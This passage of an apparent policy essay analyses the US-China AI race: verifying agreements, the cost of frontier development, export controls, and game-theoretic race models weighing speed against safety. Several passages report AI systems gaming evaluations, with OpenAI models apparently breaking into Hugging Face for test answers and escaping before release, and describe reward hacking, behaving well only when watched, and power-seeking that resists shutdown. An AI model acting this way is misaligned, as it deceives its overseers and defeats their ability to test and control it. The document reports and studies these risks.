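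On 16 November, the day *Qiushi* published its essay, the US Commerce Department announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. According to the essay, repeated rounds of export controls have eroded trust between the great powers and delayed work on military AI and joint risk assessment. Three days later Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global AI regulation and Xi asked for cooperation on safety.

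The next day Trump said that the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". According to Bessent, they had agreed that humans should always be involved when AI is used in military decisions, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi on human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China's short account of the Shenzhen meeting adds little detail, so it is hard to know how firmly Beijing considers itself bound. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami, before a trade truce expires on 10 January. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes a consultant who thinks farm trade will be much easier to settle than AI or chips.

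### What an agreement would have to check

An agreement to slow down is worth little if either side can break it unnoticed, and compliance is harder to verify for AI than it was for missiles. Rendall and colleagues note that AI "escapes easy counting", and that estimates of what a system can do are often wrong.

Compute is the easiest thing to count. If a realistic training run uses ten thousand chips and each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the run needs about 14 megawatts, which an ordinary commercial data centre can easily supply. Satellite images can show the building and its power lines, but not whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. The largest projects need many more chips and would be harder to hide.

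A limit on compute would also become less effective over time. With an efficiency gain like Moonshot's factor of 2.5, a developer could stay under the limit and still train a much more capable model than the negotiators intended. They could lower the limit every year, but they would have to agree on how much more efficient training had become, and companies keep that secret.

Inspectors would also have to visit often. If one country kept to a freeze while the other cheated and doubled its capability every four months, the cheater would be eight times as capable after a year without an inspection, but only about 1.2 times as capable after a month. But inspectors with enough access to confirm what a data centre is doing might also have enough to steal a model, and neither country will want the other's engineers in its best laboratories every month. One proposed solution is to build chips that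 record how much training they have done without revealing the model, though each side would then have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with the chips.

Export controls probably make an agreement harder to check, because they push China to make its own chips. Nvidia knows roughly how many chips it has sold, and American officials can ask. Nobody outside China can easily count the chips that a Chinese factory makes for a Chinese customer, so counting chips, one of the better ways to check an agreement, becomes less reliable as China grows more self-sufficient.

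The promises made in Shenzhen would be even harder to check. Whether a human took part in a military decision depends on what happened in a command post. American planners using Claude to choose targets in Iran got through one about every 86 seconds. Humans were involved, but an outsider can't tell how much thought they gave each target. The two sides also haven't defined a "major" action.

Testing models before release is more practical, though the two countries start from unequal positions. Most leading Chinese models are open, so American officials can download and examine them without asking, while Chinese officials can test closed American models only from outside, with the owners' safeguards switched on. A fair exchange would require the United States to give up more than it received, at least until Chinese companies stop publishing their weights. Testing before release would also miss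 any model that a company kept for its own use.

### Why some think agreement is unrealistic

Aschenbrenner expects cheating to wreck any early treaty. Bessent, who leads the talks, says that keeping the American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. There is scepticism in China too. 求是网's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Building a Fair and Reasonable Global AI Governance System Together"), a follow-up on the *Qiushi* website, concedes that full consensus is hard to reach in the short term. It recommends starting with less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. These projects are worthwhile, but cooperating on them would not require either country to limit its frontier models.

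Some Chinese scholars also reject the usual template for an agreement. In *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (苏 and 贾, 2025) ("Beyond the Nuclear Analogy Trap"), Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue that comparing AI with nuclear weapons hides differences in how the two technologies work. They add that Cold War thinking reduces the world to two players. That second point matters for verification, because a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not by itself restrain a laboratory in a third country that had downloaded Kimi K3.

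The sceptics are probably right that a verified limit on how capable models may become is a long way off. But neither government has publicly proposed such a limit, so verification isn't the current obstacle. The measures they have discussed need much less trust. A country whose AI has broken into foreign computers may want to warn the other side before it mistakes the intrusion for an attack, even if both are racing as fast as they can. If the two governments later want a stronger agreement, AI might help. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AGI could monitor arms control agreements, and in the meantime they want the United States to improve safety on its own as well as through cooperation. Acting on its own might reduce the US lead, but it wouldn't require inspectors or China's agreement.

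## What it costs to stay at the frontier

Neither government has agreed to limit its models, so a country that wants to keep up must keep paying for better ones. For years outsiders had to guess the cost from leaks. In October 2026 Anthropic published its accounts because it was about to sell shares to the public, and they show a frontier developer's costs in unusual detail.

### One developer's bill

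Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). That was nearly six times its staff costs, which rose to $1.7 billion from $489 million a year earlier. Of the latest total, $1.1 billion was in shares. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) puts the workforce at 5,300 at the end of September, so the average employee cost roughly $320,000 for the three months.

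Very little of this pays for the training run that produces a finished model. A realistic run of about 950 chip-years, or 8.3 million chip-hours, would cost $25 million at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. The best models are probably much larger, but even a run twenty times as big would cost $500 million, less than Anthropic now spends on compute in a week. (DeepSeek's famously low training cost was also for a final run only.)

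Most of the money goes on research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Research includes the big training runs and the experiments, many of which fail, that help researchers decide what to put into them. OpenAI's spending is similar. The company spent $8.6 billion on research and development in the first quarter, nearly four times its gross profit, according to 张 (2026), in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了* ("OpenAI's Rapid Growth Hits the Brakes").

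Serving customers therefore took less than $3 billion of Anthropic's compute in a half-year when they paid the company $16.3 billion. Anthropic could make a lot of money by selling its existing models and developing no new ones, at least until its customers left for better models. Nearly everything it spends beyond what that would require is the cost of staying at the frontier.

The industry prices data centres by the gigawatt of power they can draw. Anthropic agreed to pay Microsoft at least $30 billion for about one gigawatt, as 龙 reports in *IPO前的军备竞赛* ("The Arms Race Before the IPO"). The deals Anthropic signed in eleven months total as much as $517 billion over about ten years for at least 14.8 gigawatts, or about $35 billion a gigawatt, including the chips.

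Electricity is a smaller cost. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power for a year uses about 8.8 billion kilowatt-hours. At the average prices in JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), that costs $1.6 billion in the United States and $0.7 billion in China. An American company can avoid most of the difference by building near Dallas, where power costs about as much as in Beijing or Shanghai. Getting enough power is harder than paying for it. Since 2019, China has added more than 2,500 terawatt-hours of yearly generation, while the United States has added 221.

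### Why the bill comes back every year

In 2023 Anthropic spent $433 million on compute. By autumn 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) finds that OpenAI's compute spending is tripling each year. Part of this growth comes from serving more customers, but much of it comes from having to replace each model so soon. The research firm PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a benchmark lead at six to 12 months, so a lab has lost between half and three quarters of its lead after a year.

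OpenAI's autumn shows what can happen when a replacement model disappoints. GPT-6, released in September, was popular, and the company's third-quarter revenue rose by nearly 50 percent. In November it released GPT-6.2, which several early testers publicly disliked. Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) ("OpenAI Is Trapped in Growth") reports that GPT-6.2 received 5.9 percent of spending by developers who build on AI models, compared with 23.9 percent for GPT-6 at the same stage. At the end of November OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below target.

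OpenAI expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

Matching the frontier is thus a yearly expense. Suppose a government paid once for a model as good as any in the world and then stopped. If the length of task AI can complete alone kept doubling every four months, the newest models would handle tasks eight times as long within a year. The government would still have its data centre, but its chips would age too. To set up its own data centres, Anthropic is leasing capacity for only five years at a time, for a total of $125.2 billion (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

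### Twenty-three to one, or five to one

Stanford's AI Index puts private investment in AI in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of about 23 to 1 (Caixin Global, *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds*, 2026). That ratio alone may make China look further behind than it is, because it counts only the money that investors put into AI companies. It leaves out state funding and what companies such as Google and Alibaba spend on data centres from their own revenue.

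Including state funds doesn't change the comparison much. Chinese government funds invested $184 billion between 2000 and 2023, an average of less than $8 billion a year. They presumably invested more in the later years, and the total excludes cheap land, loans and electricity from local governments. Large companies' own spending matters more. JPMorganChase estimates that American firms made $490 billion of capital investments in 2025, compared with $98 billion by Chinese firms.

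| What is counted | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private investment, 2025 | $285.9bn | $12.4bn | 23 |
| The same, plus an average year of Chinese government funds | $285.9bn | $20bn | 14 |
| Companies' capital spending, 2025 | $490bn | $98bn | 5 |
| Data centres of all kinds | 53.7 GW | 31.9 GW | 1.7 |

Five to one is the fairest of these ratios for the cost of the race, because most of the spending is on chips and data centres, and large companies pay for most of those. It's still imperfect, because a dollar buys more construction and engineering in China but less compute, since Chinese companies can't freely buy the best chips.

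On this measure, Chinese companies have stayed four to eight months behind the United States with about a fifth of the spending, helped by the savings that any follower makes.

### The chips China can't buy

China's main problem is that it can't make enough advanced AI chips, and more money would not solve it. The Chinese company Huawei designs chips that come close to the best in the world when hundreds are linked together, though they use more power. But export controls keep out the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, so Chinese factories use older machines and repeat the printing in several steps, which costs more and produces fewer working chips. JPMorganChase's analysts don't expect a Chinese maker of extreme ultraviolet machines to threaten the Dutch leader, ASML, for at least ten years.

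China has buildings and power to spare. By one estimate from early 2025, up to 80 percent of its data centres may have been idle. JPMorganChase blames the shortage of advanced servers, though some local governments may have built data centres that nobody wanted.

Chinese companies have partly got round the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The older controls did not stop this because the chips never enter China. The American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times that month, Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

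Less frequent releases would increase the average lag behind the American frontier, even if each new model were as close to it at release as the last. Kimi K3 arrived 4.4 months behind. If its successor arrives six months later and is equally close, Moonshot's lag will grow to 10.4 months before dropping again, and will average 7.4. With a year between releases, the lag would grow to 16.4 months and average 10.4. Models from other Chinese companies would fill some of the gaps between releases, but many of those companies are short of the same chips.

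Moonshot has a reason to tell investors the rule is harmless and officials that it is devastating. Still, a delay of this size is plausible for a company that relies on rented chips. If real, the delay would be the clearest sign so far that the controls slow down Chinese models as well as making them more expensive.

### What the controls cost the United States

The most obvious cost is lost sales. If a third of the $98 billion that Chinese firms invested in 2025 had gone to American chip companies, those companies would have earned about $33 billion more. One third is a guess, and the true share might be much lower, because Beijing also discourages companies from depending on American chips. American technology companies argue in Washington that lost revenue leaves them with less to spend on staying ahead.

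That argument is weak during a shortage, because a chip that Nvidia can't sell to Alibaba goes to Microsoft instead. It gets stronger if demand falls. By early December The Information was reporting unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If that continues, each refused licence will cost the United States more than it did a year earlier.

China can also retaliate. In 2025 it restricted exports of critical minerals that the whole AI supply chain needs, and JPMorganChase thinks American dependence on them has made Washington reluctant to escalate. American companies also use Chinese models. CSIS points out that Airbnb, for example, runs part of its customer service on Alibaba's Qwen. If controls slow Alibaba down, Airbnb is left with an older model or a more expensive one.

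None of these costs is large compared with what American companies spend on AI. Spending $33 billion a year is a bargain for someone who expects a decisive strategic advantage, but less attractive to someone who mainly wants market share.

### Whether the money comes back

The case for the spending is that customers are paying for it. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) calculates that the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue in early 2025 and only 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, when it made an operating profit of $974 million. If this continues, the United States will get its frontier models almost as a by-product of a profitable industry.

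It may not continue. In the third quarter Anthropic's compute costs rose again, to 58 cents per dollar of revenue, partly because it bought about half its compute on short contracts at higher prices. OpenAI is much further from a profit. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in its latest reported quarter. Huxiu's figures put its revenue for that quarter at about $10 billion.

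The companies have also promised to spend far more than they earn. By November, Anthropic's commitments exceeded $895 billion, with about $448 billion due before the end of 2030 (Rubio-Licht, *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem*, 2026). The amount due by then averages over $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's revenue was running at $68 billion a year. Its customers mostly pay for what they use and can leave at any time, but Anthropic largely can't cancel its compute contracts (Dina, *'We must pay Google the difference'*, 2026). Exceptions include a deal with SpaceX that either side can end with 90 days' notice.

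Suppliers and banks now carry some of this risk. Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone are funding a company that will buy chips from Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic, and Broadcom has agreed to absorb losses on the $63 billion deal if Anthropic can't pay. The arrangement makes it easier to raise money, and Hutcheson (2026), in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, thinks finance is unlikely to be the first limit on growth. But such deals also mean that one developer's failure would spread to its suppliers and banks.

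Investors became nervous in the autumn. CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out AI infrastructure, each lost more than 30 percent of their share value in October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). On 4 December, Nvidia fell 8 percent and CoreWeave a further 12 percent after reports that OpenAI's revenue was flat. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) also cites a Senate hearing that went badly for Nvidia's chief executive. Anthropic's shares were still 45 percent above their offer price, so investors seemed to doubt particular companies more than AI itself.

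A serious crash would hurt people who never bought AI shares. CSIS notes that without information-processing equipment and software, American GDP would have grown by only 0.1 percent in the first half of 2025. But the data centres would remain, and chips would be cheaper to rent. A country that had waited could then catch up for less, without the debt left to countries that had borrowed heavily to match the leaders.

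People outside the AI industry are already paying for the build-out. AI data centres have made memory chips scarce, and the market research firm IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026, Android Authority reported in December. Buyers in countries such as Kenya and Portugal pay the higher prices too, whether or not their governments want to be in the race. In the United States, seven in ten people polled by Gallup opposed having an AI data centre built in their area. Developers also face resistance from local governments, shortages of parts and long waits for a grid connection, so some of the capacity they have announced may be built late or never.

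### One developer on a state's budget

An imaginary state has a GDP of $1 trillion, about the size of Switzerland's, and its government spends $400 billion a year at all levels. It wants to fund one developer that matches the frontier. Anthropic's compute and staff cost $11.6 billion in the third quarter, or $46 billion a year at that rate.

| Case | Yearly cost | Share of budget | Share of GDP |
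|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's current bill | $46bn | 12% | 4.6% |
| The same, without serving customers | $35bn | 9% | 3.5% |
| Next year, if compute costs double | $86bn | 22% | 8.6% |
| Next year, if compute costs quadruple | $165bn | 41% | 16.5% |

The second row assumes that serving customers takes 30 percent of compute. Even this lower cost equals the 3.5 percent of GDP that NATO members have promised to spend on core defence by 2035. The last row assumes that Anthropic's recent growth continues for one more year. Growth that fast can't last long, but until it stopped, the state would have to match whatever the leaders spent.

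Sales would pay for part of this. A developer with Anthropic's revenue would more than cover its compute and staff costs. But a newcomer would have to win customers from established companies, and with a tenth of that revenue it would recover only about $7 billion a year. It would probably also pay more for compute at first, because it would have to rent much of it at short notice. A state-owned laboratory could not easily offer its researchers shares, which made up nearly two thirds of Anthropic's staff costs.

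Getting power and chips might be a more immediate obstacle than money. Anthropic has contracted for 14.8 gigawatts, more than the 11.9 gigawatts of all the data centres in the European Union. A government that approved the full $46 billion tomorrow would still have to find the power and wait for chips, and by the time it had both, the models it had set out to match would be old. If ten such states shared the current cost, each would pay a little over 1 percent of its budget, but they would have to agree on where to build.

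## Speed and safety

A developer can also stay ahead by being less careful, for example by testing a new model for two weeks instead of two months. This seems cheaper than building a new data centre, but if something goes wrong, the harm may fall on other people. Supporters of racing worry that time spent on safety will let China catch up. How serious either problem is depends on how much speed a developer gains by being less careful.

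### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of caution s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk depends only on the winner's caution.

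A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a safe AI and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival builds a safe AI, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. The team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, all n teams are in the same position and choose the same s. If one team then cuts its caution by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, an expected loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1.

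With µ = 1, two bitter enemies (e = 1) choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five such teams choose s = 0.2, which raises the chance to 80 percent. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to these cases and to teams that know more about each other.

| Chance of disaster (µ = 1) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
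| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer in every column. Knowledge of capabilities makes it more dangerous, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's caution depends on its lead, Δ, and the level of enmity, e. The second team can overtake only by being less cautious than the leader by more than Δ, and this gamble is worthwhile when the leader's caution is above Δ/e. The leader therefore sets its caution at Δ/e. Against a bitter enemy (e = 1), it accepts a 90 percent chance of disaster with a lead of 0.1 and a 50 percent chance with a lead of 0.5. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that a large lead leaves room for caution, and it also means that close races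 are the most dangerous.

These percentages are not forecasts. When µ is 1, dropping every precaution gives a team an advantage as large as the strongest possible team has over the weakest. When µ is 2, two bitter enemies who know nothing choose complete safety, because skimping on precautions no longer gets them far enough ahead. The model's implications for real companies therefore depend on how much precautions slow them down, which it leaves open.

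Enmity is the factor that governments can most easily change. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might reason like those in the Cold War who said "Better dead than Red" and preferred the risk of nuclear war to defeat. That is an enmity of about 1. At the other extreme, a country that would lose little by coming second has almost no reason to take risks. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) assumes in its two-country model that a racing country's AI has an 85 percent chance of being safe. If winning safely is worth 1, losing safely 0.9 and a disaster 0, a country does better by losing to a careful rival than by racing and winning, which is worth only 0.85 on average.

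### Whether rivals slow down by themselves

The teams in Armstrong's model choose once, but real companies can watch each other and change speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can do this. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high enough, both keep to the safe pace without a government telling them to. At risk levels in between, either outcome is stable, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

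How high the risk must be before firms choose to slow down depends on what they stand to lose. In the simplest version of the model, two evenly matched firms are better off slowing down together only if the yearly risk of disaster exceeds the profit growth they would give up. If profits grow by 30 percent a year in a race and 10 percent at the safe pace, the risk has to be above 20 percent a year. Few people outside the firms would accept a risk that high. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to slow down if they cared about the wider losses.

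They also find that secrecy makes restraint harder, because a firm that hides its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong's result, that knowledge is dangerous, differs because his teams never get to respond to each other. Knowing a rival's position tempts a team to gamble if it moves only once, but discourages gambling if the team expects the rival to speed up in return. American and Chinese companies have competed for years and react to each other's releases, so openness about capabilities probably makes their race safer.

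Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much a common rule might slow a race. Three laboratories start with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and finish with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, they take 18 months and face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If a rule holds all three to the same slower pace, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and don't measure the danger of the real race.

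Gan's comparison of remedies is more useful. If every laboratory must devote 25 percent of its compute to safety, up from 5 percent, but may still race, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75 to 54 percent. One laboratory slowing down alone achieves much less than a rule slowing all three. On 29 September 2026, five leading AI developers and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan concludes that the accord won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by going faster. A rule slowing all three would slow it, but takes 51 months longer, many times the American lead. The United States could hardly impose such a rule on its companies unless China did the same.

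*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that people who play such games also take more risks when they are losing. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the rules of the same game. In each round a company moves forward 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely, and a company that has played unsafely may lose everything at the end. If the greatest possible risk of that loss is below about 52 percent, always playing unsafely is the stable choice. Between that level and 92 percent, safe play and unsafe play can both be stable. In the game, however, unsafe play endangers only the company that chooses it. An AI that escapes control would also harm a company that had played safely, so being careful would benefit a company even less if its rival was careless.

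### Overtaken, at war or out of control

A race between countries adds dangers that companies don't create by themselves. Rendall and colleagues identify three: the rival could overtake, the race could start a war, and nobody could control the resulting AI.

They argue against racing on the grounds that only one country can come first, with no guarantee that it would be the United States. This argument depends on their claim that China isn't yet racing to superintelligence, since fear of being overtaken would otherwise be a reason to go faster. If they are right about China, an American sprint could bring in a competitor with more electricity and more factories, and turn a fairly comfortable lead into a contest that the United States might lose.

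War could come about in several ways. Faster weapons leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, which may tempt a government to let AI decide whether to launch nuclear missiles. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision, and a weaker country that felt it was falling behind might find the idea attractive. Because AI is hard to count, two governments could also each believe that they would win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a government that merely believed AI could find its hidden submarines and missile launchers might fire early for fear of losing them.

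A country that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage might attack before that happens. Governments have started preventive wars for similar reasons. An attack on AI could begin with sabotage or hacking and escalate to missile strikes on data centres. The temptation would be greatest if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way and the leader couldn't convincingly promise not to use its advantage. Such a promise is hard to believe because nobody could enforce it once the leader had that advantage. Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, is the most likely place for such a crisis to turn into war.

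Rendall and colleagues also give good reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Superintelligence is still theoretical, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Hacking might not stop a rival's programme, and bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over computers that seem to be doing nothing harmful. But the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. I think a preventive war is unlikely while the two countries' released models are only months apart, because neither has much to fear from the other yet. But racing encourages secrecy, and if one country stopped releasing its best models, war would become more likely because the other would have to guess how far behind it was.

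Losing control of AI is the new danger. Developers train AI partly by rewarding good results, and a capable system may find ways to earn the reward that they didn't intend, as the OpenAI models apparently did when they broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test. The system may also behave well only when its trainers are watching, and frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them. In the 2023 expert survey, 40 percent of AI researchers thought power-seeking AI was at least as likely as not to emerge by 2043. A system could seek power without being hostile to anyone, because most goals are easier to reach with more resources and without being switched off.

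Racing makes this worse in a way that better testing can't fix. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that much safety research tries to find out whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use to a company that will carry on whatever the answer is. They also mention a case in which OpenAI seems to have put other priorities ahead of safety. It promised 20 percent of the computing power it had then secured to a team working on the control of superintelligence. According to press reports, it did not keep the promise, and it disbanded the team in 2024. OpenAI's nearest competitors were American, so this can't be attributed to China.

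### What the proposed rules would cost

If careful development were almost as fast as careless development, none of the racers would gain much by skimping on safety. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that this is roughly true under the rules that safety advocates have actually proposed. He looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government about any that could.

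Alexander puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do similar tests, at about $5 million and $15 million. He allows $25 million for a company to do the same, which is at most a thousandth of a guess of $25 billion to $75 billion for training GPT-6, which had not yet come out. People who worked at AI laboratories told him that most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times as high, or 1 percent. He adds another 1 percent for demands that might come next, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. Together, these would reduce a tenfold American advantage in compute to 10/1.02, or about 9.8.

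Alexander estimates that ten times the compute gives a lead of one to two years. Compute grows by multiplication, so a logarithmic scale suits it, and on that scale losing 2 percent of compute means losing only three to six days.

The cost of training is the weakest number. At the prices in Anthropic's accounts, a single finished run probably costs hundreds of millions of dollars at most, and $25 million would be 5 percent of a $500 million run. But a company also pays for the experiments that lead up to the run. Anthropic's research compute now costs about $28 billion a year, if serving customers still takes 30 percent of the total, and $25 million is less than a thousandth of that. Alexander's ratio holds if "training" means a year of research and a company doesn't have to repeat the whole exercise for every small update.

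He also considers the case where he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. Ten rules at 10 percent each would double the cost of training and halve the American advantage to fivefold. By his own conversion, the US would lose three and a half to seven months, about the size of the whole lead. So a few cheap rules are harmless, but many expensive ones might not be. Safety rules vary in cost, so anyone who wants to know whether a rule threatens the lead has to look at that rule.

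Delay has to be calculated separately from spending, because more money can't recover lost time. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that asks companies to give the government early access to new models. The review is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier version of the order, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). Thirty days is between an eighth and a quarter of the American lead, and 90 days would be between three eighths and three quarters.

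A 30-day review could reduce the American lead slightly or eventually eliminate it, depending on whether engineers can keep working during the review. If they can, every model comes out a month late, and the lead in released models shrinks by one month and no further. If they have to wait, a company that would have released a model every three months releases one every four. It then makes only nine months' progress in a year, and a lead of four to eight months disappears in 16 to 32 months, provided that nothing delays the Chinese.

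Some of the rules under discussion go much further than those whose cost Alexander estimated. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed in June 2026 that outside experts be required to test the most powerful models, and that the government be able to block a model's release, much as the American aviation authority can ground an aeroplane. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could speed up the other three. If the government held back one model in ten for three months, the delay would average only nine days per model. But the company with the blocked model would lose all three months, and investors would have to plan for that.

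The company could presumably keep using the blocked model for its own research. That would protect the lead, but it wouldn't stop an AI from escaping before release, as the OpenAI models did. A rule that addressed this danger would have to slow the research itself. Gan roughly estimates that a laboratory that cuts the share of its compute used for research from 50 to 25 percent would finish in about 22 months instead of 18. The delay is only four months because the laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime. That would use up the lead at the low end of recent estimates but not at the high end.

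### The argument over drag

Companies say that even modest rules are a handicap. Abiri calls the premise behind this claim the "low drag" assumption. Despite the name, it holds that rules slow development a lot and that removing them would make it noticeably faster. If this is wrong, giving up safety rules gains nothing, however valuable a lead might be.

His evidence against it comes mainly from other industries. In Britain, the financial regulator's "sandbox", which lets firms test new products under supervision, cut the time to authorisation by 40 percent. In the United States, the median time to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after companies began paying fees that funded the regulator. California's rules on car emissions helped create Tesla.

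These examples show that good regulators can be much faster than bad ones, but not that regulation is as fast as having none, because the first two cases only compare a regulator's procedure with its own slower one. A review of 9.9 months is fast for a drug, but it is longer than the American lead in AI. Tesla benefited from a rule that created demand for its product, whereas a rule requiring safety tests doesn't obviously create demand for a more capable chatbot.

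Abiri's account of China is more helpful, since regulation matters to a race only if it slows one side more than the other. China has had binding rules on generative AI since 2023, though American lobbyists like to describe it as a place where companies release what they want. Baidu held back its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for about six months while officials completed a security assessment. By March 2025, 346 services had registered under these rules. American companies could therefore accept a good deal of regulation and still be no more heavily regulated than their Chinese competitors. But the Baidu case also shows that a badly run review can delay a release by six months, which is what American companies fear.

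Their best reply is about time and uncertainty more than money. They say capabilities double every few months, so a model that waits for approval may be out of date by the time it is approved. OpenAI told the British government that companies decide where to train models partly by looking for clear rules, and that investment and talent will follow. These points fairly explain why vague or slow rules do harm, but they support having clear, quick rules rather than none. Abiri concedes that bad rules can be very expensive. The American banking law of 2010 raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

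Small AI companies could suffer in the same way. A test that costs $25 million is trivial for Anthropic but takes a quarter of the budget of a start-up with $100 million. In August 2026 the government and the leading companies agreed on a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about not being kept informed. The bills Alexander studied cover only the biggest developers, and exempting small ones in this way would solve most of this problem.

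Some safety measures also protect a lead. SB 53 makes large developers report how they secure their models' weights, and measures that stop an AI from escaping can also stop spies from stealing it. Chips that report their location would help verify a treaty and make smuggling harder. Alexander contrasts the rules with chip exports, citing an estimate that generous sales to China could cut the American compute advantage from tenfold or more to about twofold. Anyone alarmed by a fall from 10 to 9.8 should be much more worried about this larger drop.

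### Letting the careful side win

There is also a respectable argument that safety requires racing. If somebody will build dangerous AI anyway, it would be better for the most careful developer to build it first. Anthropic has worked on this theory since it was founded. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, calls it a middle way between leaving AI to authoritarian powers and building it recklessly. He hoped that a careful company's success would push its rivals to compete on safety too, in a "race to the top". According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*, he applied the same idea to countries in January 2026, arguing that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe.

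Simple numbers can test the argument. Suppose a careful developer has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster if it wins, a careless one has a 50 percent chance, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk is 30 percent. If the careful developer buys more chips and raises its chance of winning to 75 percent, the overall risk falls to 20 percent. But if it gets the same improvement by skimping on safety, which raises its own risk to 30 percent, the overall risk rises to 35 percent. Skimping increases the overall risk once the careful developer's own risk passes about 23 percent. These figures hold only if the careless developer doesn't respond by becoming even more careless.

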